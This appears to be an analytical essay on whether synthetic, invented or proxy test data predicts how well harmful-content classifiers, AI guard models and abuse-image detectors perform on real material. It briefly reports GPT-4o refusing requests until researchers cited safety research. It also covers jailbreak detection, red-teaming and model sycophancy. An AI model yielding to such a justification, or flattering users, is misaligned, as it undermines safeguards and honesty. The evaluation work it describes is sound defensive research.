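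Tonneau and colleagues trace some of the errors to detectors confusing offensive tweets with hateful ones. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive without attacking a group. Few academic collections cover hate against political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in the random tweets (in German). Detectors did better where the collections' targets matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. The correlation is based on 12 samples, and India, one of the samples on which detectors did best, also had the most hate, which raises average precision regardless of how well the targets match.

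If matching the targets is what matters, posts written to order about the right targets might predict a detector's performance better than real posts about the wrong ones. None of these studies tested that. The writers would also need to know the right targets, which *HateDay* identified by labelling a random sample.

Such a sample takes a lot of annotation. About 80 of the 20,000 English tweets (0.4%) were hateful, so the annotators made about 750 judgements for every hateful tweet. With 80 hateful tweets, an estimated recall of 30% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

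### Sentences built to find a fault

Eighty hateful tweets are also too few to show what kinds of hate a detector misses. *HateCheck* addresses this with 29 kinds of test, which Röttger and colleagues chose based on earlier research and interviews with people in civil society groups. Many of the tests contrast similar sentences. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". A detector that flags both is reacting to the word "hate", and a single overall score on real posts could easily hide that.

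The *HateDay* results show that an average precision of 87.2% on *HateCheck*'s invented sentences is a very poor predictor of performance on Twitter. But those sentences can still expose faults that real tweets also trigger. When Tonneau and colleagues read the harmless tweets with the highest scores, they found many that only quoted or reported somebody else's hate speech. *HateCheck* tests for this fault with harmless replies that quote a hateful statement to oppose it.

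Some tests of this kind cannot be adapted to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits the tests on slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

### Comments from invented personas

Machine-made posts aren't always too easy for detectors to catch. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, language models wrote comments for real Reddit threads as invented users, each with a biography and a way of provoking people. The table shows the average share of harmful comments that four detectors caught in each collection.

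| Collection | Origin | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| CONAN | Compiled by experts | 94% |
| Multi-target CONAN | Compiled by experts | 93% |
| Qian-Gab | Posts from the network Gab | 91% |
| Qian-Reddit | Posts from Reddit | 84% |
| COVID-HATE | Posts about the pandemic | 69% |
| CADD | Posts from Reddit | 63% |
| Persona comments, abuse of the kinds in CADD | Machine-made | 31% |
| ELF-HP | Trolling comments from Reddit | 29% |
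| ELF22 | Trolling comments from online platforms | 24% |
| Persona comments, trolling | Machine-made | 13.5% |

The sets that experts compiled were the easiest for the detectors. For both abuse and trolling, the detectors caught machine-made comments at roughly half the rate of comparable human-written ones. But they also caught a smaller share of the human-written trolling than of the machine-made abuse, so the kind of harm matters as well as who wrote it. The personas made the comments more varied. Llama used 6,776 different words in its 3,000 trolling comments with personas, compared with 4,044 without them. The machine-made set was also more varied in meaning than any of the human-written sets, by one measure.

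The low detection rates are harder to interpret. The study counts a comment as harmful if it undermines people's ability to take part in a discussion in good faith, which includes misleading others and changing the subject. One of its examples mocks K-pop singers for their plastic surgery, which a detector of hate and threats may be right to let through. People judged only 100 of the comments, and half of those were deliberately helpful, so telling harmful from helpful was easier than deciding whether a borderline comment breaks a platform's rules.

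The generators' safety training probably pushed the comments towards subtle abuse as well. GPT-4o refused every request for the more explicit kinds until the researchers explained that the comments were for safety research, and it still refused 43.5% afterwards. The researchers accepted that such models may produce less overt aggression, since they aimed to find what detectors miss. A difficult test set is useful for that purpose, but 31% may be too low as an estimate of recall on Reddit, by as much as the 90% in *Synthetic vs. Gold* was too high.

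### The 184 pairs

The strongest apparent support for replacing real posts comes from an appendix to *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. The study tests whether language models will carry out an innocent task, such as translation, on harmful text. Its harmful texts were machine-written, so the researchers checked whether real ones would have given different results. They took 200 posts from 4chan, had uncensored language models rewrite them, and kept 184 pairs of originals and rewrites.

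For each text, the researchers counted how many of nine tasks led a model to produce a harmful response. The averages for the real posts and the rewrites differed by no more than 3% for any of the nine models. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 3.27 on the real posts and 3.20 on the rewrites. The study reports no significant differences and concludes that using synthetic data was proper.

This is reasonable evidence of how language models respond to harmful text, but it doesn't show whether a classifier detects that text. A model may be equally likely to translate an insult and its paraphrase even if a classifier flags only one of them.

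The pairs are unsuitable for testing classifiers anyway because of how they were selected. OpenAI's moderation service had labelled all 200 original posts harmful, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if the service labelled it harmful too. The service's recall is therefore 100% on both halves of the 184 pairs. Another classifier that reacts to similar features would probably also show too small a difference in recall between the originals and the rewrites.

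The informative figure is the 92% of rewrites (184 of 200) that the service flagged before the second filter. The other 16 may have become harmless in the rewriting, in which case it was right to drop them. If they were still hateful but in words the service didn't recognise, the filter removed the cases a tester would want to see. Any rewording was also likely to push some posts below the service's threshold, because the originals had all passed it and some had probably only just done so. The comparison also left out real posts that the service misses.

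*PersonaHate* has a milder version of this problem. Its hateful personas come from 4chan posts that Perspective scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity, so they reflect the kinds of hate that Perspective already recognised.

The pairs also provide little evidence about posts that a model invents from scratch. A rewrite takes its target, its argument and often its hints from a real writer, whereas an uncensored model made up both the harmful questions and the answers in the study's main collection.

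Researchers could settle the matter for classifiers by comparing recall on real hateful posts with recall on rewrites of them. They would start with posts that people had judged hateful, whether or not any classifier had flagged them, and people would also judge which rewrites were still hateful. If recall matched, testers could share the rewrites instead of the originals, which would make the people who wrote the originals harder to identify, though testers would still have to find the real posts first.

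## Do invented prompts predict how well a classifier guards an AI model in use?

A company that offers an AI model can place a classifier between the model and its users to read the users' requests, the model's answers or both. If the classifier is itself a language model, developers call it a guard model. Real data for testing a guard model consists of private conversations, which normally only the company running the service holds.

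Researchers elsewhere therefore write test prompts themselves or have a language model generate them. Companies do the same when real examples are too rare or too sensitive. In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2025) write that public test sets also miss harms that depend on the business. They add that guard models in use often face attacks that look harmless out of context. For example, a request for an account holder's address may be routine from a bank clerk but attempted fraud from someone else.

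### ToxicChat

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early test set of real requests to a chatbot. The researchers randomly sampled the first messages that people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of the 10,166 messages in the final set, 7.1% were toxic. Separately, the researchers labelled 1.75% as jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

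They then ran four existing tools on half of the set, using the recommended thresholds where the provider gave one.

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Google's Perspective | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% |

HateBERT has high recall, but its precision is below the 7.1% share of toxic messages, so flagging messages at random would have worked slightly better.

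Perspective's recall of 2.7% mostly reflects its threshold. Google recommended flagging scores above 0.7. Lin and colleagues also used Perspective to reduce their labelling work, by treating every message that scored below about 0.04 as harmless. In a trial, this rule missed only one of 48 toxic messages and removed 61% of the messages from the first round of labelling. Perspective could therefore separate toxic from harmless messages to some extent, but nearly all the toxic ones scored too low for a threshold meant for online comments. People usually state their views in comments, but they ask a chatbot questions or give it instructions, which can look friendly even when the aim is harmful.

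The study didn't run the four tools on older test sets, so it doesn't measure how far their recall fell. Perspective did much better on *HateCheck*, but with a lower threshold and a different definition of harm.

In a second, fairer comparison, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on different collections and tested each version on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat had a recall of 69% and a precision of 76%. Training on Jigsaw, an older toxicity collection, gave a recall of only 19%. Training on RealToxicPrompts gave a recall of 68% but a precision of only 37%. The best older collection by F1 was ConvAbuse, which contains abuse aimed at chatbots, so training on data from a similar setting probably helps.

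### Newer guard models on real conversations

Newer guard models also score poorly on ToxicChat. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, had an F1 of 54% on ToxicChat and 99% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers assembled. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, scored 51% and 98%.

These pairs of figures aren't comparable, because HarmBench contains no harmless items, as *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) notes, so a guard model can't raise a false alarm on it. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 100% on HarmBench and 13% on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 3's F1 on HarmBench corresponds to a recall of 98%. If its recall on ToxicChat were just as high, a false positive rate of about 12.5% would lower its F1 to 54%. Its low score on ToxicChat could therefore come from missed harm, false alarms or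 both, and a company would respond differently to each.

AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it gives better evidence. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.996 on machine-made conversations but only 0.695 on human-written ones. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, scored 0.997 on the human-written conversations, about the same as on the machine-made ones. A test on machine-made conversations alone would have suggested that the two models were about equally good. Two simpler methods in the study, which combine several warning signals, did worse than guessing on the human-written conversations.

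The harmless half of that human collection consists of 222 conversations from ordinary use that people had shared through a website called ShareGPT, but red-teamers wrote the harmful half. Qwen3Guard's near-perfect score may therefore partly reflect differences between how red-teamers and ordinary users write. The drop in Llama Guard's score is more convincing, because it happened despite any clues those differences gave.

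The harmless examples in a test can be enough to make it too easy. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) first tested a jailbreak detector on 183 harmless conversations that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated about subjects such as cooking and travel. It then used 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, and found that the generated ones overstated the detector's performance. Real users discuss crime, medicine and politics for good reasons, and a detector has to let most of that through. But WildChat also contains some real jailbreaks, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

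Public prompts can also stop being a fair test once developers have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on public prompts and on new, unpublished ones. The largest version of Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, below IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, which fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. The study suggests that Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the public prompts. This is a strong reason to keep a test set private, but it doesn't show how either model would do on real traffic, since the new prompts were also made for testing.

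Real test items aren't always harder to classify than synthetic ones. *Libra* (2025), which covers guard models for Chinese, reports that its smallest model classified 79.7% of the real items correctly and 74.2% of the synthetic ones.

Collections of real conversations also differ in the share of messages flagged. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of user messages in its own collection, compared with 3.1% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.1% in WildChat. These shares are only a rough guide to prevalence, because a second detector gave very different rates on the same messages.

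### The nuclear-risk classifier

Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. After red-teaming Claude in a secure environment for a year, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed the agency to share it, and Anthropic built the classifier from it.

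The agency had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could give the other its best test material. Instead, Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate more test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic generated more than 300. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels.

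The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. All the errors were therefore missed harmful prompts, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts equalled 3.8% of all prompts. This implies that about 73% of the 300 prompts were harmful and about 80 prompts were harmless.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 prompts, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, if one nuclear conversation in a thousand were an attempt at misuse, precision would be only 2.5%. The result therefore fits both a classifier that almost never flags an innocent user and one whose flags are nearly all mistaken. The recall figure is more certain, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but only for prompts of this kind.

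The test also wasn't fully independent of the classifier. Both drew on the agency's knowledge of what a worrying conversation looks like, so neither would cover a kind of request the agency hadn't thought of. Anthropic refined the classifier after the agency's feedback and repeated the cycle. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the synthetic prompts as material for both training and testing. If the final score includes prompts that had already guided changes to the classifier, it is probably too high.

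Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic and found that actual conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic examples. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. That is a good argument for a second check. It also shows that a classifier can raise no false alarms in a test because the test leaves out a whole kind of harmless conversation. A prompt generator could have included questions about the news, but nobody could have listed every future event that would make people curious about nuclear weapons.

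Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well in practice, but it gives no error rates for real traffic. As an example of success, it reports that the classifier flagged prompts from its own red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running. Because they didn't know, this is a better test than the first one, but they had still invented the prompts. Recall on real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon remains unknown, and there may be too few such attempts to measure it.

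### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI has an enormous number of real conversations and has started to design tests around them. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report released with a new product that July, introduced a test set called Production Benchmarks. The conversations in it resemble those on OpenAI's services, cover several languages and usually run over many messages. OpenAI created it because recent models scored almost perfectly on an older set of forbidden requests, so the company could no longer use that set to tell whether a new model was safer.

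These sets test whether a model's own answers are safe, not whether a classifier flags them, but they show how much the choice of prompts can change a safety score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for four models on both sets. The table shows the share of answers that an automated grader did not mark as unsafe, first on the older set and then on Production Benchmarks.

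| Category | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 98.3% → 57.3% | 99.1% → 65.8% | 100% → 69.2% | 98.3% → 65.6% |
| Violent crime | 100% → 63.3% | 100% → 84.5% | 100% → 81.7% | 100% → 74.4% |
| Sexual content about minors | 100% → 93.9% | 99.0% → 86.2% | 100% → 96.7% | 97.1% → 86.6% |

GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers about non-violent crime rose from 1.7% to 42.7%. On violent crime, the four models were indistinguishable on the older set, but the best and worst were 21 percentage points apart on the new one.

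OpenAI made the new set both more realistic and more difficult, so the fall can't be attributed to realism alone. Nor does the result mean that 43% of real requests of this kind led to an unsafe answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which still uses Production Benchmarks, explains that OpenAI built them around conversations that its existing models had not yet handled ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

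Choosing test items this way also favours new models. Suppose an old and a new model each answer a random 10% of conversations unsafely. If the test contains only conversations the old model got wrong, the old model scores about 0% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges this effect for a related test in the same document, saying it expected earlier models to do badly because the prompts had been designed to defeat them.

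Parts of the new set have already become too easy. In March 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 listed a perfect score for that model on non-violent crime, and three successive models had perfect scores on extremism.

OpenAI's biological safeguards use a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower model to judge whether they are dangerous. OpenAI tested the fast classifier on a representative sample of its traffic and reported 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision. It had chosen the threshold to make recall at least 95%, so precision is the more informative figure. However, a machine supplied the labels, and the classifier detects only whether a conversation is about biology, not whether it involves misuse.

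OpenAI tested the second model on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, using labels from biologists. Recall was 83.8% and precision was 64.7%. Both would probably be higher on an unselected sample of biology conversations with the same share of dangerous ones. Neither test measures the share of real biological misuse that the two stages catch together.

In another part of the same evaluation, invented prompts were harder for the new model to answer safely. When biologists tried to get dangerous information out of it, 12.1% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 3.1% on a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic. Experts who know what information would be dangerous and are trying to get it can write more demanding prompts than most users do.

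Tests that resemble real traffic can predict changes in real use reasonably well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the main GPT-5 model with GPT-4o on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of test conversations of this kind, GPT-5's sycophancy score was 64% lower. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. This is only one comparison, and sycophancy is common enough to measure in a random sample of answers. Requests for help with a weapon are far rarer, so the same check would need a much larger sample.

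### Self-harm queries and the wrong kind of score

Some researchers judge a set of invented prompts by how many failures it provokes. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a Google method that divides a subject into three levels of topics and searches published research for the groups and countries affected. A language model then writes queries that combine these details. They compared these queries with human-written ones and with generic synthetic ones, which a model wrote from little more than a definition of self-harm.

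The table shows the share of self-harm queries that three unnamed guard models classified as safe.

| Guard model | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 36% | 73% |
| B | 14% | 11% | 56% |
| C | 40% | 2% | 47% |

Guard C let through the most human-written queries but the fewest generic synthetic ones. A company that relied on the generic set would have picked the worst guard model for human-written queries.

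Rashid and colleagues treat the high figures for NodeSyn as evidence that guard models miss subtle queries. That may be partly true, but not every query about self-harm should be flagged. The method generates queries for groups such as researchers and healthcare professionals, and the human reviewers checked whether queries were relevant to self-harm, not whether they were harmful. A guard model is right to pass a nurse's question about treating an injury. The human-written set is also an uncertain standard. It comes from a paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, so its texts may not be requests to an AI model.

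The researchers also collected answers to the queries from four AI models. On average, an automated grader judged 16.5% of the answers to NodeSyn's most detailed queries harmful or risky, while the guard models flagged between 0.6% and 4.2%. Part of this gap comes from different definitions, because the grader counted an answer as risky if it failed to offer help resources where they were needed, while the instructions for guard C covered only dangerous content. Human reviewers also found errors in 8.6% of the cases they checked, which is high given that some reported failure rates are about 2%.

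In the study, a dataset counts as better if it elicits more violations, but a higher count doesn't show that the queries resemble real ones. One AI model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the human-written queries and 9.9% of NodeSyn's. If it gave unsafe answers to 2% of real users' queries, the human-written set would predict that rate almost exactly and still count as the worse dataset. The researchers would have needed a sample of real queries to learn which set predicts better.

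### What users agreed to

ToxicChat's messages came from the Vicuna demo, which told users that it collected their conversations and might distribute them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Users were anonymous, and the researchers removed the personal details they could find, did all the labelling themselves and required people to request access to the data. But anonymity makes it hard for users to withdraw, since nobody can tell which messages were theirs. As with donated family photographs, a user's consent doesn't cover other people they wrote about, such as an ex-partner.

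The notice may also have affected the sample. People who know that a research team may publish their messages might leave out private problems, or come to see what the chatbot will refuse. The 7.1% share of toxic messages therefore may not match the share on a commercial service where people expect privacy.

When reviewers search real messages for harmful ones, most of the people who lose privacy did nothing wrong. The ToxicChat team labelled about 5,700 messages by hand to find roughly 720 toxic ones, even after a program had removed many harmless messages. On a service where harm is rarer, reviewers would read far more harmless conversations to find the same number, some of them about illness, debt or a failing marriage.

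Companies can test on their own traffic without publishing it. This is less intrusive than publishing, but users may know less about it. OpenAI describes its benchmark conversations as representative of real traffic, which leaves open whether they contain users' actual words. Its tests of how GPT-6 Astra treats teenagers use examples derived from real use, including ones about self-harm and eating disorders. Someone who wrote to a chatbot in distress may have accepted the terms of service months earlier, and probably wasn't thinking about test sets when accepting the terms or when writing.

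A service's general terms may give enough permission for a program to score conversations in order to protect that service. Letting employees read the conversations is a larger step, and publishing them or giving them to another company should require separate permission. But volunteered conversations would be much better for measuring false alarms than for measuring recall, because someone who plans to misuse a model has little reason to volunteer.

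## What do lawful proxies tell us about detecting child sexual abuse imagery?

Volunteers can't supply a test set of child sexual abuse images, because hardly any developer may lawfully hold one. Most researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are lawful and related to recognising abuse, such as detecting adult pornography or estimating a person's age from a face. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) named this practice in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*. They think a good proxy should also copy the conditions the police work under, such as having few labelled images and modest computers.

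Developers can publish classifiers trained only on lawful images, and others can then check them. They have to keep a classifier trained on abuse images private, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from a model. The usual design therefore combines two classifiers trained on lawful images, one that detects sexual content and one that recognises children, and assumes that together they will find sexual images of children.

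### Multiplying the parts

Suppose one program recognises the sexual content in 95% of abuse images and another recognises the child in 95% of them. If their errors are independent, both succeed on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the images. If they never fail on the same image, both succeed on 90%, and if they always fail together, both succeed on 95%. A developer whose programs really achieved 95% on each part could therefore count on the combination catching at least 90% of abuse images, however the errors are related.

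Developers usually test the two parts of a combined detector on other images: adult pornography for the program that detects sexual content, and ordinary photographs for the one that estimates age. Both may score 95% on those tests. But if the age program recognises the child in only 70% of abuse images, and the other program still catches 95%, the combination catches 66.5%. Even on ordinary images, the best detector in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* has a recall of 75.3%, which would limit the combination to about 72%.

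Some evidence suggests that age estimation works worst on the abuse images it is needed for. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) used RCPD, a collection held by Brazil's Federal Police in which about 10% of the images show no visible face. A police officer examined how the study's programs had grouped the images and found that one group consisted mostly of abuse images whose faces were missing or hard to detect, so an age estimator that needs a face can't help with them.

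Multiplying false positive rates is just as misleading. The sexual-content program is supposed to react to adult pornography, so only the age program can prevent a false alarm there. If the age program mistakes 5% of the adults for children, the combination flags 4.75% of these images, compared with the 0.25% obtained by multiplying two 5% false positive rates measured on ordinary photographs. On a seized drive with 20,000 pornographic images of adults and 200 abuse images, that would mean 950 false alarms and about 180 correct flags. For photographs of children at the beach, only the sexual-content program can prevent a false alarm.

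### Adult pornography as the test

*Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2020) contains no test on abuse images. The team ran Yahoo's pornography classifier at the University of León on 6,000 public images, half of them adult pornography and half harmless. Its accuracy was 74% to 75%. The paper is mainly about speed, such as how much faster the classifier runs on Linux than on Windows. The title mentions child sexual abuse because the classifier was one part of a police tool for finding abuse images, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how well it recognises abuse.

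*Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (He, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) also used only lawful images. The researchers work at the AiLECS Lab, which runs My Pictures Matter, but for this study they took adult images from Reddit and existing collections. They write that they don't condone such reuse more broadly and did it to make their results comparable with other work. A newer type of image model outperformed older ones on these images, but a Polish study gives reason to doubt that it would also do so on abuse images.

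In *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) tested a classifier on real material through Dyżurnet, the hotline for illegal content at the Polish research institute NASK. They ran their programs remotely and never saw the illegal images. The hotline's experts had labelled 7,688 images, mostly from public reports, and 4,918 of them were sexually explicit. The table shows how often five versions of the classifier correctly separated explicit images from others, both on the hotline's images and on a public collection of adult pornography and harmless scenes.

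| Training images | Hotline images | Adult-pornography test |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| Hotline and neutral photographs | 90.2% | 75.9% |
| Hotline, neutral photographs and adult pornography | 87.5% | 78.3% |
| The same, with extra hotline images | 90.2% | 81.1% |
| Neutral photographs and adult pornography only | 71.0% | 79.4% |
| None (calls everything explicit) | 64.0% | – |

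The second version also had the extra hotline images. Compared with training on hotline images alone, training without any hotline material raised accuracy on the adult test by 5 percentage points and lowered it on the hotline's images by almost 19. A developer who had only the adult test would have ranked the classifier trained without hotline material second of the five, but it came last on the hotline's images, 7 points above a program that labels every image explicit.

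Different definitions may explain some of the fall. Gutfeter and colleagues found that many of the video frames in the adult collection weren't explicit by the hotline's standards. The classifiers trained on hotline images also had an advantage, because the same experts labelled their training and test images. But a police force or platform that adopts the hotline's definition needs a classifier that follows it, so the lower score is still the relevant one.

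A detector can score perfectly on a proxy task and still make errors on the real one. Some developers use detectors of intimate body parts. According to the hotline's labels, such parts are visible in about 94% of the explicit images and 9% of the others, which include pictures of children bathing. A flawless body-part detector would have a recall of about 94% and a false positive rate of about 9% as a detector of explicit images. Better training can't remove these errors, because they come from the choice of task.

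The Polish comparison tested whether classifiers could detect sexual content, but not whether they could tell children from adults, who also appear in the hotline's collection. Only 3% of the people marked in the images were boys, so the overall score is also weak evidence of how well the classifiers work on images of boys.

### Recognising the room

Investigators can learn from where an image was taken, and Brazilian officers told researchers that offenders seldom record child sexual abuse in public places. Valois, Macedo and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, built a program that sorts photographs into eight kinds of place, including bedrooms, children's rooms and bathrooms. The program first learned from unlabelled images, a method called self-supervised learning. On publicly available photographs, its balanced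 accuracy, the average of its accuracy in each category, was 71.6%.

Brazil's Federal Police labelled 392 indoor images from a research collection and ran the program on them. Coelho and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 36.7% on police material. That is better than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight categories, but about half the program's score on public photographs.

A second lawful test did not predict this fall. Valois and colleagues had collected 80 more photographs, partly from low-income homes around the world, to test the program on unfamiliar places. It classified 62 of them correctly, or 77.5%, which is higher than its original score. The individual errors were more informative. The program recognised only four of the ten children's rooms and labelled five of the other six as bedrooms, and it later had trouble distinguishing children's rooms from bedrooms in police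 images too.

Coelho and colleagues tested a program that compares each image with five labelled examples of every category. With public photographs as examples, its balanced accuracy was 69.3% on public images and 43.4% on 374 images that a Federal Police officer had labelled. When the examples came from the police collection instead, accuracy on the police images rose to 63.4%, compared with 73.5% when both examples and test images were public. Using five police examples per category therefore seems to reduce the gap between public and police images from 26 points to 10.

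The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The police sample contained only six of the eight categories, so the program had fewer wrong answers to choose from when its examples came from that sample. The paper's 0.09-point margin of error covers only the random choice of examples, and with 374 images, the 63.4% could be off by about 5 points. Still, real examples could plausibly help, since police officers told the researchers that bedrooms in the public collection tend to look like pictures in a magazine.

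Recognising a room is a different task from recognising abuse, and some images show too little of a room to recognise. Police labelled 615 random images for Valois and colleagues and found that 118 were outdoors and 105 showed too little of the surroundings to classify.

### What the Brazilian benchmark measures

RCPD, a 2018 dataset, allows a direct test on abuse images, but only the police can run the test. It contains 836 images of abuse, 286 of adult pornography, 508 harmless images of people and 508 without people. An image counts as abuse if it shows a child aged 13 or under together with nudity or sexual activity, so a good score doesn't establish that a classifier recognises the abuse of children over 13.

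Ernesto and colleagues combined seven lawful models, covering nudity, pose, objects, scenes, age and gender, and skin tone, by training a small final program on their outputs and RCPD's labels. For comparison, they gave the same kind of final program the output of DINO, a general-purpose image model. The table also includes earlier programs, including the one in *Attention over scene graphs*, which uses the objects in an image and their relations instead of the pixels.

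| Program | Abuse images it learned from | Recall on RCPD | Precision on RCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuDetective, which looks for nudity | None | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| Yahoo's classifier with an age estimator | None | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| Coelho and colleagues' scene program | Five | 91.0% | 60.6% |
| Scene-graph program | Part of RCPD | 76.6% | – |
| Seven lawful models combined | Part of RCPD | 87.5% | 88.6% |
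| DINO | Part of RCPD | 85.5% | 83.3% |

The scene program had high recall, but its overall accuracy was 65.4%. Half of its test images showed abuse, so it must have flagged about 60% of the others. The results for the two oldest programs also call for caution. NuDetective's recall and precision would give an accuracy of about 73% on the full collection, but Ernesto and colleagues list 57.4%.

The two programs built without abuse images had the lowest recall. They are also older, so access to real labels can't explain the whole difference. But the labels seem to matter more than the particular proxies. Once the final program could learn from real material, replacing all seven specialised models with DINO, a general model, reduced recall by only 2 points and precision by 5.

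Ernesto and colleagues' headline result is a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, the average of recall and the share of harmless images that the program lets through. This was the best score among all 127 combinations of the seven models, which they compared on one set of images. On a separate test set, the same combination scored 87.0%, with a recall of 84.0%. The test set was a fifth of RCPD and had about 167 abuse images, so the recall figure has a margin of error of about 6 points.

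RCPD also hardly tests whether a classifier can tell children from adults. A program that recognised sexual content perfectly but ignored age would catch every abuse image and wrongly flag the 286 images of adult pornography, which are 22% of the images without abuse. Its balanced accuracy would be 89%. The nudity model alone scored 90.5% on the images used for choosing a combination. On the seized drive in the earlier example, the same program would flag 20,200 images, only 1% of them abuse. Ernesto and colleagues acknowledge that the small share of adult pornography may favour nudity detection.

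The age-and-gender model did far worse, with a balanced accuracy of 52% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%. RCPD has about 400 harmless images of children, so a program that recognised every child but ignored sexual content would score about 85%. Some of the shortfall could come from the model's dependence on visible faces, and some from the final program's settings, which the researchers had chosen for all seven models together. The score doesn't support the idea that an off-the-shelf age estimator can handle the part of the task that involves recognising children.

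Separating abuse from adult pornography is a harder test. *Child Pornography Image Detection Through Deep Learning Techniques* (Vitorino, 2016) reports up to 87% accuracy on it. If the error rate were 13% on both kinds of image, the program would catch 174 of the 200 abuse images on the seized drive and raise 2,600 false alarms. The later paper *Leveraging deep neural networks to fight child pornography* describes training the program first on lawful images and then on abuse images. The resulting model improved on existing tools, but its makers couldn't distribute it.

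AttM-CNN, which Gangwar and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies a pornography detector and then an age detector. According to He and colleagues, the Spanish police provided 5,000 abuse images for the project, which also had 1.1 million images from an adult collection. Ernesto and colleagues quote its accuracy as 92.7% on its developers' own data. If half the images in a test showed abuse, 92.7% accuracy could mean a recall anywhere from 85% to 100%. Outsiders can't narrow that range because neither the model nor the data is public.

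### Do developers need offender data?

Kale and colleagues, at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, argue that accurate classifiers for filtering the prompts and outputs of AI models require data from offenders. Developers can write rules for such a filter or have testers invent prompts, but these may not reflect how offenders behave, and few organisations have real examples to check them against. RCPD only partly makes up for the lack of a public benchmark, because outsiders can't obtain the dataset, though they can benefit from it.

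Thorn sells a classifier for previously unseen abuse images, so it benefits if customers believe they can't build a good one themselves. But the Polish and Brazilian results, which come from public institutions, support the same view.

Work on file names seems at first to be the best counterexample. In *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier that didn't need to open any images. It used about a million file paths, which give a file's name and the folders it is in. On storage devices it hadn't trained on, its accuracy was 97% and its recall was 94%. They point out that a file path isn't itself a record of the crime and doesn't carry the legal restrictions that images do.

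However, the file paths came from real cases collected by Project VIC, an organisation that supports investigators. The classifier could learn from them only because someone had already determined what the files contained. Developers who use metadata therefore don't have to hold abuse images, but they still need data from offenders.

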